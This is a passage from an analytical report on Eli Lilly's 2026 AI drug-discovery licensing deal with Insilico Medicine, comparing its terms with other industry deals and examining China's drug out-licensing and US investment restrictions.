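Zhavoronkov told CNBC that Lilly was ahead of Insilico in some areas of AI. He told STAT that "Lilly is better in AI than Insilico" and that no other company was. He may have been flattering a customer. When Insilico announced its deal with Takeda in July, he put Takeda in his top three for AI, along with Lilly and Novo Nordisk, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico keeps partnership sprint apace in $600M biobucks collab with Takeda* (2026).

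Still, his claim about Lilly is plausible in at least one area. Lilly has much more data on how the body absorbs, clears and tolerates different molecules, so its models should be better at predicting these things. That would also make Lilly a better buyer, because it could run Insilico's molecules through its own models before deciding what to pay.

Being better at AI wouldn't immediately give Lilly the molecules, though. Even a Lilly team that matched Insilico's speed would need 12 to 18 months to produce its own candidate, and it might fail or find that Insilico's patents covered the best designs. Meanwhile, another drugmaker could license Insilico's molecule.

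The price also looks reasonable next to the cost of doing the work in-house. Based on a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues, a large drugmaker spent about $18 million (roughly $27 million in today's money) on discovery for each preclinical candidate, including the cost of failed programs. Judging by Insilico's accounts, at least $86 million of Lilly's upfront payment was for existing molecules, which would cover the discovery of about three candidates. If Lilly received more than three, it probably paid less than its own laboratories would have spent. If it received only one or two, it paid extra for speed or for an unusually valuable drug, a premium that the GLP-1 pill could justify.

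Lilly also needs more drugs than it can discover on its own, because patents on its main weight-loss drugs will start to expire in the 2030s. If each candidate has an 8% chance of approval, Lilly would need about 12 candidates to expect one new drug. It can find more candidates with in-house AI or license them from other companies, and it has enough cash to do both.

### Insilico's other customers in 2026

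Zhavoronkov told Fierce Biotech that Insilico was signing so many deals because it had many molecules to offer. In July it had 31 candidates, most of them available for licensing. However, the largest of its other deals that year were for research that had yet to produce a drug.

In January, Insilico and Servier agreed to look for cancer drugs together. In June, Insilico agreed with SK Biopharmaceuticals to look for drugs for diseases involving both the nervous and immune systems. Insilico will do the discovery work, and SK will handle late-stage development and sales. Insilico will receive single-digit royalties, at or below the bottom of its usual range. Chu (2026), in *SK Biopharm taps Insilico in $2.5B AI CNS drug discovery deal*, calls the agreement "milestone-heavy"; less than 1% of the headline value is due at or near the start.

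Under the July deal with Takeda, Insilico has to deliver molecules that meet criteria set in advance, and Takeda gets exclusive worldwide rights to those it selects.

Press reports have overstated the upfront payments in the SK and Takeda deals. A BioSpace article reposted as Awesome Capital's *Insilico’s AI design engine bags deal with Korean biotech worth possible $2.5B+* (2026) describes SK's $18 million as an upfront payment, but RTTNews (2026) reports "up to" $18 million, including near-term milestones. Fierce Biotech also called Takeda's $60 million upfront, but according to Insilico Medicine's *Partnership to leverage Pharma.AI platform for novel drug candidates* (2026), the amount includes project initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones. Insilico's guaranteed cash on signing must therefore be lower than reported in both deals, which makes Lilly's $115 million stand out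 more.

### Whether the Lilly deal is unusually large

Pharmaceutical Executive's *Eli Lilly and Insilico Enter $2.75 Billion Research and Licensing Agreement* (2026) called the deal one of the largest in AI drug discovery. The table below compares it with other prominent deals since 2024. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Date | Buyer and AI company | What the buyer gets | Upfront | Headline value |
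|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2024 | Lilly, Isomorphic Labs | Small-molecule research | $45 million | $1.75 billion |
| Jan. 2024 | Novartis, Isomorphic Labs | Small-molecule research | $37.5 million | $1.24 billion |
| Sept. 2024 | Novartis, Generate:Biomedicines | Research on protein drugs | $65 million | Over $1.07 billion |
| Oct. 2024 | Roche, Dyno Therapeutics | Research on delivering gene therapies | $50 million | Over $1.05 billion |
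| April 2025 | Sanofi, Earendil Labs | Two existing antibodies | $50 million | About $1.8 billion |
| June 2025 | AstraZeneca, CSPC | Research on oral drugs | $110 million | $5.3 billion |
| Aug. 2025 | Lilly, Superluminal | Small-molecule research | – | $1.3 billion |
| Nov. 2025 | Lilly, Insilico | Small-molecule research | – | About $100 million |
| Jan. 2026 | Lilly, Chai Discovery | A custom antibody design model | – | – |
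| Jan. 2026 | Servier, Insilico | Cancer research | $32 million | $888 million |
| **March 2026** | **Lilly, Insilico** | **Existing oral drugs and research** | **$115 million** | **$2.75 billion** |
| April 2026 | Lilly, Profluent | Research on DNA-editing enzymes | – | Over $2.25 billion |
| June 2026 | SK Biopharmaceuticals, Insilico | Research on brain and nerve diseases | Up to $18 million, with near-term milestones | Over $2.5 billion |
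| June 2026 | Lilly, Absci | Shares | $40 million | $40 million |
| July 2026 | Takeda, Insilico | Research in several disease areas | About $60 million, with near-term milestones | About $600 million |
| Oct. 2026 | AstraZeneca, Insitro | Research partnership | – | $1.5 billion |
| Nov. 2026 | MSD, Isomorphic Labs | Small-molecule cancer research | – | – |
| Dec. 2026 | Lilly, Biolojic Design | Research on antibodies with several targets | – | Over $1 billion |

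Nine deals other than Lilly's with Insilico have both an upfront figure and a headline value, not counting the Absci shares. Their median upfront payment is $50 million, and their median headline value is about $1.24 billion. Lilly's deal with Insilico has 2.3 times the median upfront payment and 2.2 times the median headline value.

Part of the difference is that Lilly bought several existing drugs plus a research program, whereas most of the other deals were for research that had not produced a molecule at signing. Sanofi's purchase from Earendil is a closer match. Sanofi paid $25 million upfront for each of two antibodies that had not entered human trials. If Lilly's $86 million was for three or four small molecules, it paid about the same per drug.

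AI companies have received larger amounts when the drug was more advanced. In January 2026 AstraZeneca agreed to pay CSPC $1.2 billion upfront, more than ten times Lilly's payment to Insilico, in a separate deal for long-acting obesity injections. CSPC designs such drugs with the help of AI, but AstraZeneca was also paying for a molecule ready for its first human trial and for a way to make injections last a month.

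Investors have put far larger sums than these payments into AI drug discovery. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to Lazarus. *Isomorphic adds MSD to partner roster, and other deals* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reported that the company raised another $5 billion shortly before its deal with MSD in November. The $5 billion is more than 40 times Lilly's upfront payment to Insilico. Drugmakers have been more cautious than investors, even though they know more about what makes a good drug.

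### Trust in AI, or cheap options

One explanation for these deals is that drugmakers now trust AI to design better drugs. Outlook Business' *Eli Lilly & Insilico Medicine Ink $2.75Bn AI Drug Discovery Deal* argues that companies that once treated AI as an experiment are now committing serious capital, and predicts that Pfizer, Merck and AstraZeneca will face pressure to do more deals of their own. The Insilico investor Garri Zmudze made a similar claim in *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*. However, a partnership shows only that the buyer thought the price was acceptable.

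The other explanation is that drugmakers are buying cheap options on molecules they would want regardless of how they were designed. An option is the right to spend more later if things go well. AstraZeneca's 2025 contract with CSPC gives it an explicit option to license each candidate. Lilly's freedom to stop funding a licensed drug works in much the same way.

A drugmaker can find such an option worthwhile without believing that AI improves a drug's chances. Suppose an approved weekly obesity pill would be worth $5 billion to Lilly today, after milestones and royalties. If Lilly expects to spend an average of $100 million on trials, allowing for the chance of stopping early, the $115 million upfront payment brings its total spending to $215 million. The deal then breaks even at a 4.3% chance of approval, below the 5% to 8% for an ordinary preclinical candidate. If the drug were worth only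 $1 billion, the break-even chance would be 21.5%, and Lilly would need either much more confidence or several drugs in the package.

Lilly's deals with other companies also support the option explanation. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $100 million upfront in a five-target deal with InnoCare, a Chinese company known for a blood cancer drug (Taylor, 2026, *Lilly puts up $100M, plus billions on the backend*). The deal's headline value of $3.3 billion is higher than that of the Insilico deal (Everson, 2026, *Eli Lilly and InnoCare Pharma agree on $3.3bn drug research deal*). InnoCare isn't an AI specialist, yet it got almost the same upfront payment as Insilico had six months earlier. In June Lilly expanded its work with Abbisko, another Chinese drug developer, in a deal worth up to $1.9 billion, according to the German report *Neuer Forschungspakt* (2026).

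Lilly's DNA editing deals allow a similar comparison. Before it hired Profluent to design DNA-editing enzymes with AI, Lilly signed a deal worth more than $1 billion with Seamless Therapeutics, which is known for evolving the same kind of enzyme in the laboratory. The Profluent deal has about twice the headline value, but it covers several programs, while the Seamless deal focuses on hearing loss. Lilly apparently wanted the enzymes and was willing to get them by either method.

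However, the option explanation doesn't fit everything Lilly has done. When it hired Isomorphic and Profluent, there was no finished molecule to inspect, so it was relying on their methods. Its spending on the supercomputer and the Nvidia laboratory makes sense only if it expects AI to improve its own research. Lilly probably trusts AI as a tool for chemists, but it has shown much less sign of believing that an AI-designed molecule is more likely to work in patients than any other molecule with equally good data.

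Outside observers are similarly divided. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum wrote in November that confidence in AI seemed to be at an all-time high, but was "highly doubtful" that it would cure most diseases within ten years. The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026) quotes the investment analyst Kevin Gade, who said AI would have to "apprentice under successful scientists over a long period of time". If Gade is right, companies like Lilly have an advantage because they employ those scientists and own the results of their experiments. In *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, the education company DeepLearning.AI accepts that AI speeds up drug discovery but considers it an open question whether the resulting drugs will pass trials more often.

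### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Prices would be the most direct evidence of whether drugmakers trust AI. If they do, they should pay more for an AI-designed molecule than for a conventional one with the same target, stage and animal data. Companies rarely publish enough detail to check this. Lilly's deals with Insilico and InnoCare allow a rough comparison because they share a buyer and a year, and they show little or no premium for AI. If the Insilico package contains only one or two drugs, however, its price per drug would look much more like a premium.

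A drugmaker that trusted AI to understand disease would pay well for molecules against new targets picked by software. Zhavoronkov says large drugmakers usually wait for Phase 2 results before they do that, and Lilly's deal seems to be no exception. A large upfront payment for an untested target identified by PandaOmics would be a real change from that practice.

If Lilly starts human trials of several of the drugs by the end of 2027, that would be another sign that it expected them to work when it signed the deal. Trials of the less fashionable molecules would be stronger evidence, because Lilly would move quickly with any promising obesity drug.

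Clinical results will eventually show whether trust in AI drug discovery is justified. Bilodeau (2026) wrote in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that some of the most closely watched AI drugs could soon give an indication. A few prominent results won't settle the question. If the true Phase 2 success rate is 40% for AI drugs, compared with 29% for the industry, researchers would need about 140 results to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and Jayatunga and colleagues had ten. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* cites a count of 173 AI-enabled programs in human trials in mid-2025, but many were still in Phase 1, so 140 Phase 2 results are probably several years away.

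Ellis-Taitt (2026) points out in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that drugmakers can act on early gains from working with the big AI labs without waiting for trial results. A drugmaker can see within months whether a tool helps its chemists find a good molecule sooner. Ellis-Taitt argues that smaller specialists therefore have only a short time to show that they offer something drugmakers can't get from the AI labs. Ilancheran finds in *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map* that AI suppliers to the drug industry are consolidating.

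This makes prices harder to use as evidence, because greater trust in AI could lead drugmakers to pay specialists less. McClain told Lazarus that as AI tools become cheaper and more common, drugmakers will pay less to license them, and only the owner of a drug will have bargaining power. He has an interest in this argument because he runs a company that owns drugs, but Insilico's deals are consistent with it. Lilly paid $115 million upfront for a deal that included existing molecules, while SK and Takeda together promised at most about $78 million in early payments for research alone.

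## China's part in the deal and in global drug licensing

Insilico operates in several countries but does its early laboratory work in China, so the drugs Lilly licensed are at least partly Chinese. Chinese companies' drug licensing to foreign buyers is growing fast, and deals in the first half of 2026 were worth up to nearly $110 billion. The US government wants to restrict American investment in Chinese biotechnology, but as of early December, no US rule in force or proposed would stop a license like Lilly's.

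### How Chinese Insilico is

| Part of the company | Location |
|---|---|
| Registration | Cayman Islands, since 2018 |
| Stock exchange listing | Hong Kong |
| Address on press releases | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| AI development | Reportedly Canada and the Middle East |
| Early laboratory work | Mainland China |
| Human trials | Mainly China, with some in the United States and Australia |
| Main source of revenue, first half of 2026 | American customers |

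China Daily (2025) reported in December that Insilico had operations on the Chinese mainland and offices in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, the United States and Canada. Insilico Medicine (2026) issued the notice of its August earnings calls from Cambridge, but listed Beijing time first and offered one session in English and another in Mandarin.

The Chinese authorities evidently consider Insilico a Chinese company. Before the Hong Kong listing, China's securities regulator approved the sale of up to 108.9 million shares, which matches the 94.7 million in the offering plus the 14.2 million that the banks took in January. China requires this approval from companies that do most of their business on the mainland, even if they are registered elsewhere.

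American officials would probably reach a similar conclusion. Insilico Medicine's interim report defines "China" as excluding Hong Kong, but the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) explains that the US government counts Hong Kong and Macau with China when it restricts investment. A company run from Hong Kong is therefore unlikely to escape those restrictions by registering in the Cayman Islands.

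Insilico probably divides its work this way for practical reasons. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a team in Canada or Abu Dhabi can get computing power more easily than one in Shanghai. Foreign drugmakers may also be more willing to share unpublished targets with software teams outside China. Chinese laboratories make and test molecules quickly and cheaply. The Hong Kong exchange attracts both mainland and international investors, and an American office is close to the largest customers.

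### Why early research costs less in China

Low development costs are one reason Western companies look for drugs in China, according to IQVIA (2026). Insilico's accounts give a rough idea of the saving. The company spent $49.3 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it had spent about $62 million by mid-August, when it had named nine preclinical candidates, or about $7 million each. This was an unusually productive year. At the spending rate of early 2025 and the average output of the previous five years, each candidate would cost about $15 million.

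A large drugmaker spent about $27 million per candidate in today's money, based on 2010 figures from Steven Paul and colleagues. Insilico's candidates cost between a quarter and a little over half as much, even though only Insilico's figures include human trials. Location explains only part of the gap, because Insilico also makes few molecules per program and works mostly on familiar targets.

Staff costs account for much of the rest. Suppose a program keeps 15 laboratory scientists busy for 15 months. If each costs $80,000 a year at a Chinese contract laboratory, the team costs $1.5 million. At $250,000 a year, a plausible full cost in Boston, it costs $4.7 million. The difference of $3.2 million is less than 3% of what Lilly paid upfront, so it would hardly affect Lilly's decision. For Insilico, saving that much on each of nine candidates would total about $29 million, almost as much as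 its first-half profit.

Contract laboratories also save Insilico from building and staffing its own facilities. It can hire more chemists when a program needs them and stop paying when the work ends. Many Chinese laboratories are close to suppliers of chemicals and test animals, which shortens the wait between rounds of molecules.

China's standard route to early human trials is slower than the American one. Since 2018, a company in China has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, compared with 30 calendar days at the FDA. In 2025 China's regulator introduced a 30-working-day track for some innovative drugs, but that is still about six weeks. China's advantage comes more from a second route, in which a hospital's doctors test an experimental treatment with an ethics committee's approval before the company files an IND application. Companies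 use this route more for cell therapies than for pills.

Insilico sometimes tests its pills first in Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. On the August earnings call, Insilico's co-chief executive Feng Ren said that volunteers in Australia had already received its drug for neurological diseases, while the Chinese trial would probably start enrolling in early 2027. Lilly can choose where to test the drugs it licensed, so China's trial rules may not affect those drugs.

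### The growth of licensing from China

Estimates of the trade differ because data companies count different things. PharmCube, a Chinese data provider, includes companies from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as well as the mainland; its totals appear in PharmaSource's *China Biopharma Out-Licensing Surges to Record $137.7B in 2025* (2026). The consultancy Evaluate counts about half as many deals, according to Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026).

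*China's Outbound Licensing of Novel Drugs* (Wu, 2026) reports the value of China's outbound drug licensing deals in the first half of 2026, as announced by the country's drug regulator. *China innovative drug out licensing deal value reaches new high* (The Standard, 2026) gives the number of deals in the same period.

| Period | Deals | Headline value | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | $13.9 billion | PharmCube |
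| 2022 | 42 | – | Evaluate |
| 2025 | 93 | – | Evaluate |
| 2025 | 186 | $137.7 billion | PharmCube |
| 2025 | – | $135.7 billion | Chinese drug regulator |
| 2026, to mid-February | 38 | About $49 billion | PharmCube |
| 2026, first half | 81 | Nearly $110 billion | The Standard and Chinese drug regulator |
| 2026, first half, without AI partnerships | – | $92 billion | IQVIA |

According to PharmCube, the number of deals nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025, and their total value rose about tenfold. The average value per deal rose from about $214 million to $740 million.

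China's share of global licensing deals has grown just as quickly, from 5% in 2020 to 21% in 2024 and 32% in the first half of 2025, according to Jefferies, an investment bank, as reported in *China-made products account for 30% of global deals in 2025* (Sami, 2025). The share is higher among large drugmakers, which got 40% of all the drugs they licensed in 2025 from China, by IQVIA's count.

A few very large deals can distort the totals. China Innovation Watch (2026) reported that AstraZeneca's January 2026 deal for CSPC's obesity drugs was worth up to $18.5 billion. In the same month, AbbVie licensed a cancer treatment from RemeGen for up to $5.6 billion. The average deal value had risen to $1.3 billion by mid-February, and The Financial Express (2026) attributed most of the rise to these two deals. They account for all of it, since the other 36 deals average about $690 million, slightly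 less than the 2025 average.

Headline values have also grown faster than guaranteed payments. In Evaluate's data, the average deal size was up 74% on 2025 by mid-April (BioSpace, 2026), but the average upfront payment was up only 22% in 2026. If both figures cover roughly the same deals, the upfront share of deal value fell by about 30%. Much of the growth in headline values therefore comes from milestone payments.

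Chinese drugs are no longer especially cheap to license. The analyst Li Watsek told BioSpace that total deal values had caught up with those for similar drugs from elsewhere. Chinese companies have become better at negotiating, and they want cash to develop more of their own drugs. Low research costs now benefit Chinese sellers more than their buyers. Lilly's terms fit this pattern, as the share of the deal's value it agreed to pay upfront was close to the industry median for drugs at this stage.

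### Insilico's claim to 7% of the total

On the August earnings call, Leah Liu told investors that Insilico accounted for about 7% of China's out-licensing in the first half of 2026, both by number of deals and by value. She did not say what data she used, but readers can roughly check the claim against the figures above.

In the first half of 2026, before its July deal with Takeda, Insilico made at most eight deals, worth at most $6.7 billion in total. Some were with Chinese customers, such as China Medical System, and licenses between companies in China don't count as licensing out of China. Only three, with Lilly, Servier and SK Biopharmaceuticals, were clearly large deals with foreign drugmakers.

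| Deals counted | Share of China's 81 deals | Share of nearly $110 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, worth $6.7 billion | 10% | 6.1% |
| The three large foreign deals, worth $6.1 billion | 4% | 5.6% |

The claim is about right for the number of deals, depending on which ones count, but somewhat high for their value. A smaller total for China would bring the share by value closer to 7%, but IQVIA's total of $92 billion is a poor choice because it leaves out AI partnerships such as Insilico's.

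Insilico's share of the guaranteed money was probably much lower than its 7% share of China's headline total for the half-year. The upfront payments from Lilly and Servier, plus everything SK could owe in the near term, come to at most $165 million, less than a seventh of the $1.2 billion AstraZeneca paid CSPC upfront. Lilly's agreement alone accounts for 2.5 of the 7 percentage points, so Insilico's share of the headline total also depends heavily on one customer.

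### Lilly's business in China

Insilico is one of several Chinese suppliers to Lilly. In February 2026, Lilly signed its seventh agreement with Innovent Biologics, which covers cancer and immune diseases and includes milestone payments of up to $8.5 billion. Lilly's 2026 deals with Innovent, Insilico, InnoCare and Abbisko have a combined headline value of about $16.5 billion. Insilico's deal makes up a sixth of that total.

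Lilly has also committed $3 billion to expand its supply chain in China (Gaur, 2026, *Eli Lilly inks $2.75B AI deal with Insilico, bets on China biotech*). This commitment is slightly more than the headline value of the Insilico deal and 26 times the upfront payment. It serves a different purpose from the Insilico deal, since a supply chain helps Lilly make and deliver its existing drugs. AstraZeneca has announced a larger plan, for $15 billion.

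An investment of this size gives Lilly a reason to stay on good terms with both governments. China's Commerce Ministry opposed the latest American proposal on biotechnology investment and reserved the right to respond, according to EconoTimes' *China Opposes U.S. Plan That Would Add Biotech to Investment Controls* (2026). If China retaliated against American drugmakers, Lilly could lose far more from its sales and factories than from the Insilico license.

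### US policy in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Possible effect on the Insilico deal |
|---|---|---|
| BIOSECURE Act | Law since December 2025; list of companies due by December 18, 2026 | Limits on federal contracts, if the list includes Insilico or its laboratories |
| Treasury investment rule | Proposed in October 2026 | Limits on new share purchases or joint ventures, but not on the license |
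| Biotech Investment National Security Act (BINSA) | Bills in the House and Senate | Control of future licenses, if Congress passes it |
| Justice Department data rule | In force since April 2025 | Limits on sending Americans' biological data to Insilico |
| FDA standards for foreign trials | In force | A need for trials outside China |

The BIOSECURE Act limits federal purchases from "biotechnology companies of concern" and federal grants that would pay for their products or services. Earlier versions named specific companies, but the final law leaves the list to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) (Baker McKenzie, 2026). After publishing the list, OMB has up to 180 days to issue guidance (National Law Review), so federal agencies may not know how to apply it until mid-June 2027.

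OMB must include on its list any biotechnology company that is on a separate Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". It can add others if a foreign adversary controls or influences them and they pose a risk to national security, including through access to sensitive biological data. Insilico sells research services and handles such data, so it meets part of the description. But OMB would also have to find that a foreign adversary controls or influences the company, and its published ownership doesn't clearly show that.

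Even a listing under the BIOSECURE Act would do limited damage to this deal. The Act does not apply to reimbursement by the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*. Lilly could therefore still sell an Insilico drug to most American patients. Selling directly to federal agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, would be harder if a listed company still supplied part of the work. Latham & Watkins notes that contracts signed before a listing get a five-year grace period.

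The listing of Insilico's contractors as Chinese military companies is perhaps a greater risk. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list of such companies. WuXi is a large Chinese contract laboratory that supplied rentosertib for Insilico's published experiments. The listing made it a company of concern under the BIOSECURE Act (Serebrov, *Wuxi Apptec insists it’s ‘not a Chinese military company’*). WuXi called the decision baseless and promised to fight it, and the Pentagon removed it from the list in November (Barrie, 2026, *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military company list*). A drugmaker that had moved its work elsewhere in June would have gained little for the money it spent.

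The Treasury proposal of October 22 would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 for AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and other sensitive technologies. The proposal would add biotechnology and prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that do certain kinds of work, including some on small-molecule drugs. The public can comment until December 7, and Treasury has not yet set an effective date.

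The proposal would cover transactions including share purchases, some loans and joint ventures, according to *1 big thing* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026). The article notes that licenses are not on the list and quotes the analyst Chris Meekins, who expected licensing to be "largely OK". *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* (Barrie, 2026) reports that the proposal would affect the popular "NewCo" model. In a NewCo deal, a Chinese company puts a drug into a new company abroad, foreign investors supply the money, and the Chinese company usually keeps some of the shares.

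Lilly's license involves no shares, so the proposal would not cover it. It should not cover the joint research either, as long as the companies work under a contract and do not set up a business together. It is less clear whether the proposal would cover a future investment like the $5 million Lilly put into Insilico's share offering. The existing program exempts shares that already trade on an exchange, but Lilly committed to its purchase before trading began.

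The proposal would also prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system it covers, so Insilico could fall under the rule in a second way. The current program prohibits only investments in more powerful or sensitive AI systems and requires notice of some others, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026).

The biotechnology part is less clear. As WilmerHale summarizes it, the ban covers the use of a biological system to "modify, enhance, produce or control" a drug compound. Insilico's chemists make pills by chemical synthesis, which needs no living system, but they test the drugs on cells and animals. Treasury would have to decide whether that testing counts as a use the ban covers.

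Lilly's $3 billion plan may be more exposed than the license. The current program covers some new operations that American companies set up in China. The final rule might cover a factory for small-molecule drugs if it keeps that provision and defines biotechnology broadly.

Only BINSA would directly control licenses. The House bill would add biotechnology to the COINS Act and cover licensing deals with Chinese companies as well as joint ventures and investments, according to PharmaSource's *Congress Proposes Federal Oversight for US-China Drug Licensing Deals*. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on August 6, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*. The COINS Act still did not cover biotechnology in late October, so neither bill had become law by then.

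BINSA probably wouldn't undo the Lilly license, since laws like this normally apply to new transactions. It could affect Lilly if the company wanted to add drugs to the agreement or license molecules from the joint research under a new contract. Lilly would be safest if the March contract already gives it the rights to those molecules.

The data rule matters mainly for the joint research. It restricts transfers of large sets of sensitive personal data to China and companies linked to it, with a threshold of 100 people for human genomic data and 10,000 for health records. It exempts many FDA-regulated trials and the data that regulators need to approve a drug. If Lilly wanted Insilico to search American patients' genetic data for clues about a disease, Lilly might need to keep the data on its own systems and run the software there. Work on a molecule's structure involves no patient data.

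In 2022, the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Lilly had licensed from Innovent, because the main trial had taken place only in China. The FDA wanted evidence that the results applied to American patients. Lilly can avoid this problem with Insilico's drugs by running trials in several countries from the start. Insilico has a bigger problem with rentosertib, whose Phase 3 trial is in China.

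### The arguments over limits

Supporters of limits worry most about jobs, skills and supplies. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) that American companies should not strengthen China's biotechnology industry while laboratories at home stand empty. He wants companies to discover, develop and make medicines in the United States. Olivia Kosloff of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, similarly argued in Fierce Pharma's *As calls for COINS Act expansion grow* that drugmakers are giving up the industry's future for short-term profits and that the market won't correct this by itself.

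This argument has some merit. Lilly's upfront payment helped turn Insilico's loss into a profit, and Insilico will spend some of the money on more research in Chinese laboratories. If American drugmakers keep buying early-stage drugs abroad, small companies in Boston and San Francisco will find fewer buyers, and young chemists will have fewer places to learn skills that are slow to rebuild once lost.

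The worry about supplies applies less to this deal because Lilly's license covers manufacturing, so Lilly can make the drugs in Indiana. A license can also reduce dependence on China by transferring knowledge of how to make a drug to an American company. Lilly's supply chain investment is more relevant to the worry about supplies than its license is.

Security officials also fear that China could use advances in biotechnology for weapons or surveillance. Owens and Bettelheim reported that Caitlin Frazer, executive director of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, called the Treasury proposal "a prudent step". But a pill that acts on the GLP-1 receptor has no obvious military use, and Insilico already had the molecule. The stronger security argument is that Insilico could spend Lilly's payment on other AI or biology research. That would justify checking what a seller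 does, but not banning companies from licensing its drugs.

Industry groups broadly accept the security aims but fear the side effects of restrictions. John Crowley, head of the trade association BIO, said "we cannot restrict our way to success" and warned that broad rules would create uncertainty for investors. C4IP (2026), which campaigns for strong patent rights, also warned of unintended harm to American biotechnology. Treasury acknowledged that restrictions could damage public health and American businesses.

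Lower research costs in China could benefit patients by letting drugmakers test more candidates, which should bring more new drugs to market. The savings are unlikely to make those drugs cheaper, though, because companies set prices mainly by what insurers and patients will pay.

A licensing ban would also leave a gap, because it would bind only American companies and the foreign businesses they control. AstraZeneca, Sanofi and Takeda could still license Chinese drugs and sell them in the United States. If Congress had blocked Lilly's deal, another drugmaker might have licensed Insilico's GLP-1 pill and competed with Lilly. To prevent that, Congress would have to bar Chinese-discovered drugs from the American market, and patients would lose access to them.

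Chinese companies' lower costs may also limit the effect of milder measures. After the Pentagon listed WuXi in June, analysts expected foreign drugmakers and Chinese companies to keep cooperating at the same pace, according to *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (Zhang, 2026). Lilly's deal with InnoCare supports this, since Lilly signed it in September, while WuXi was still on the list and BINSA was pending in Congress.
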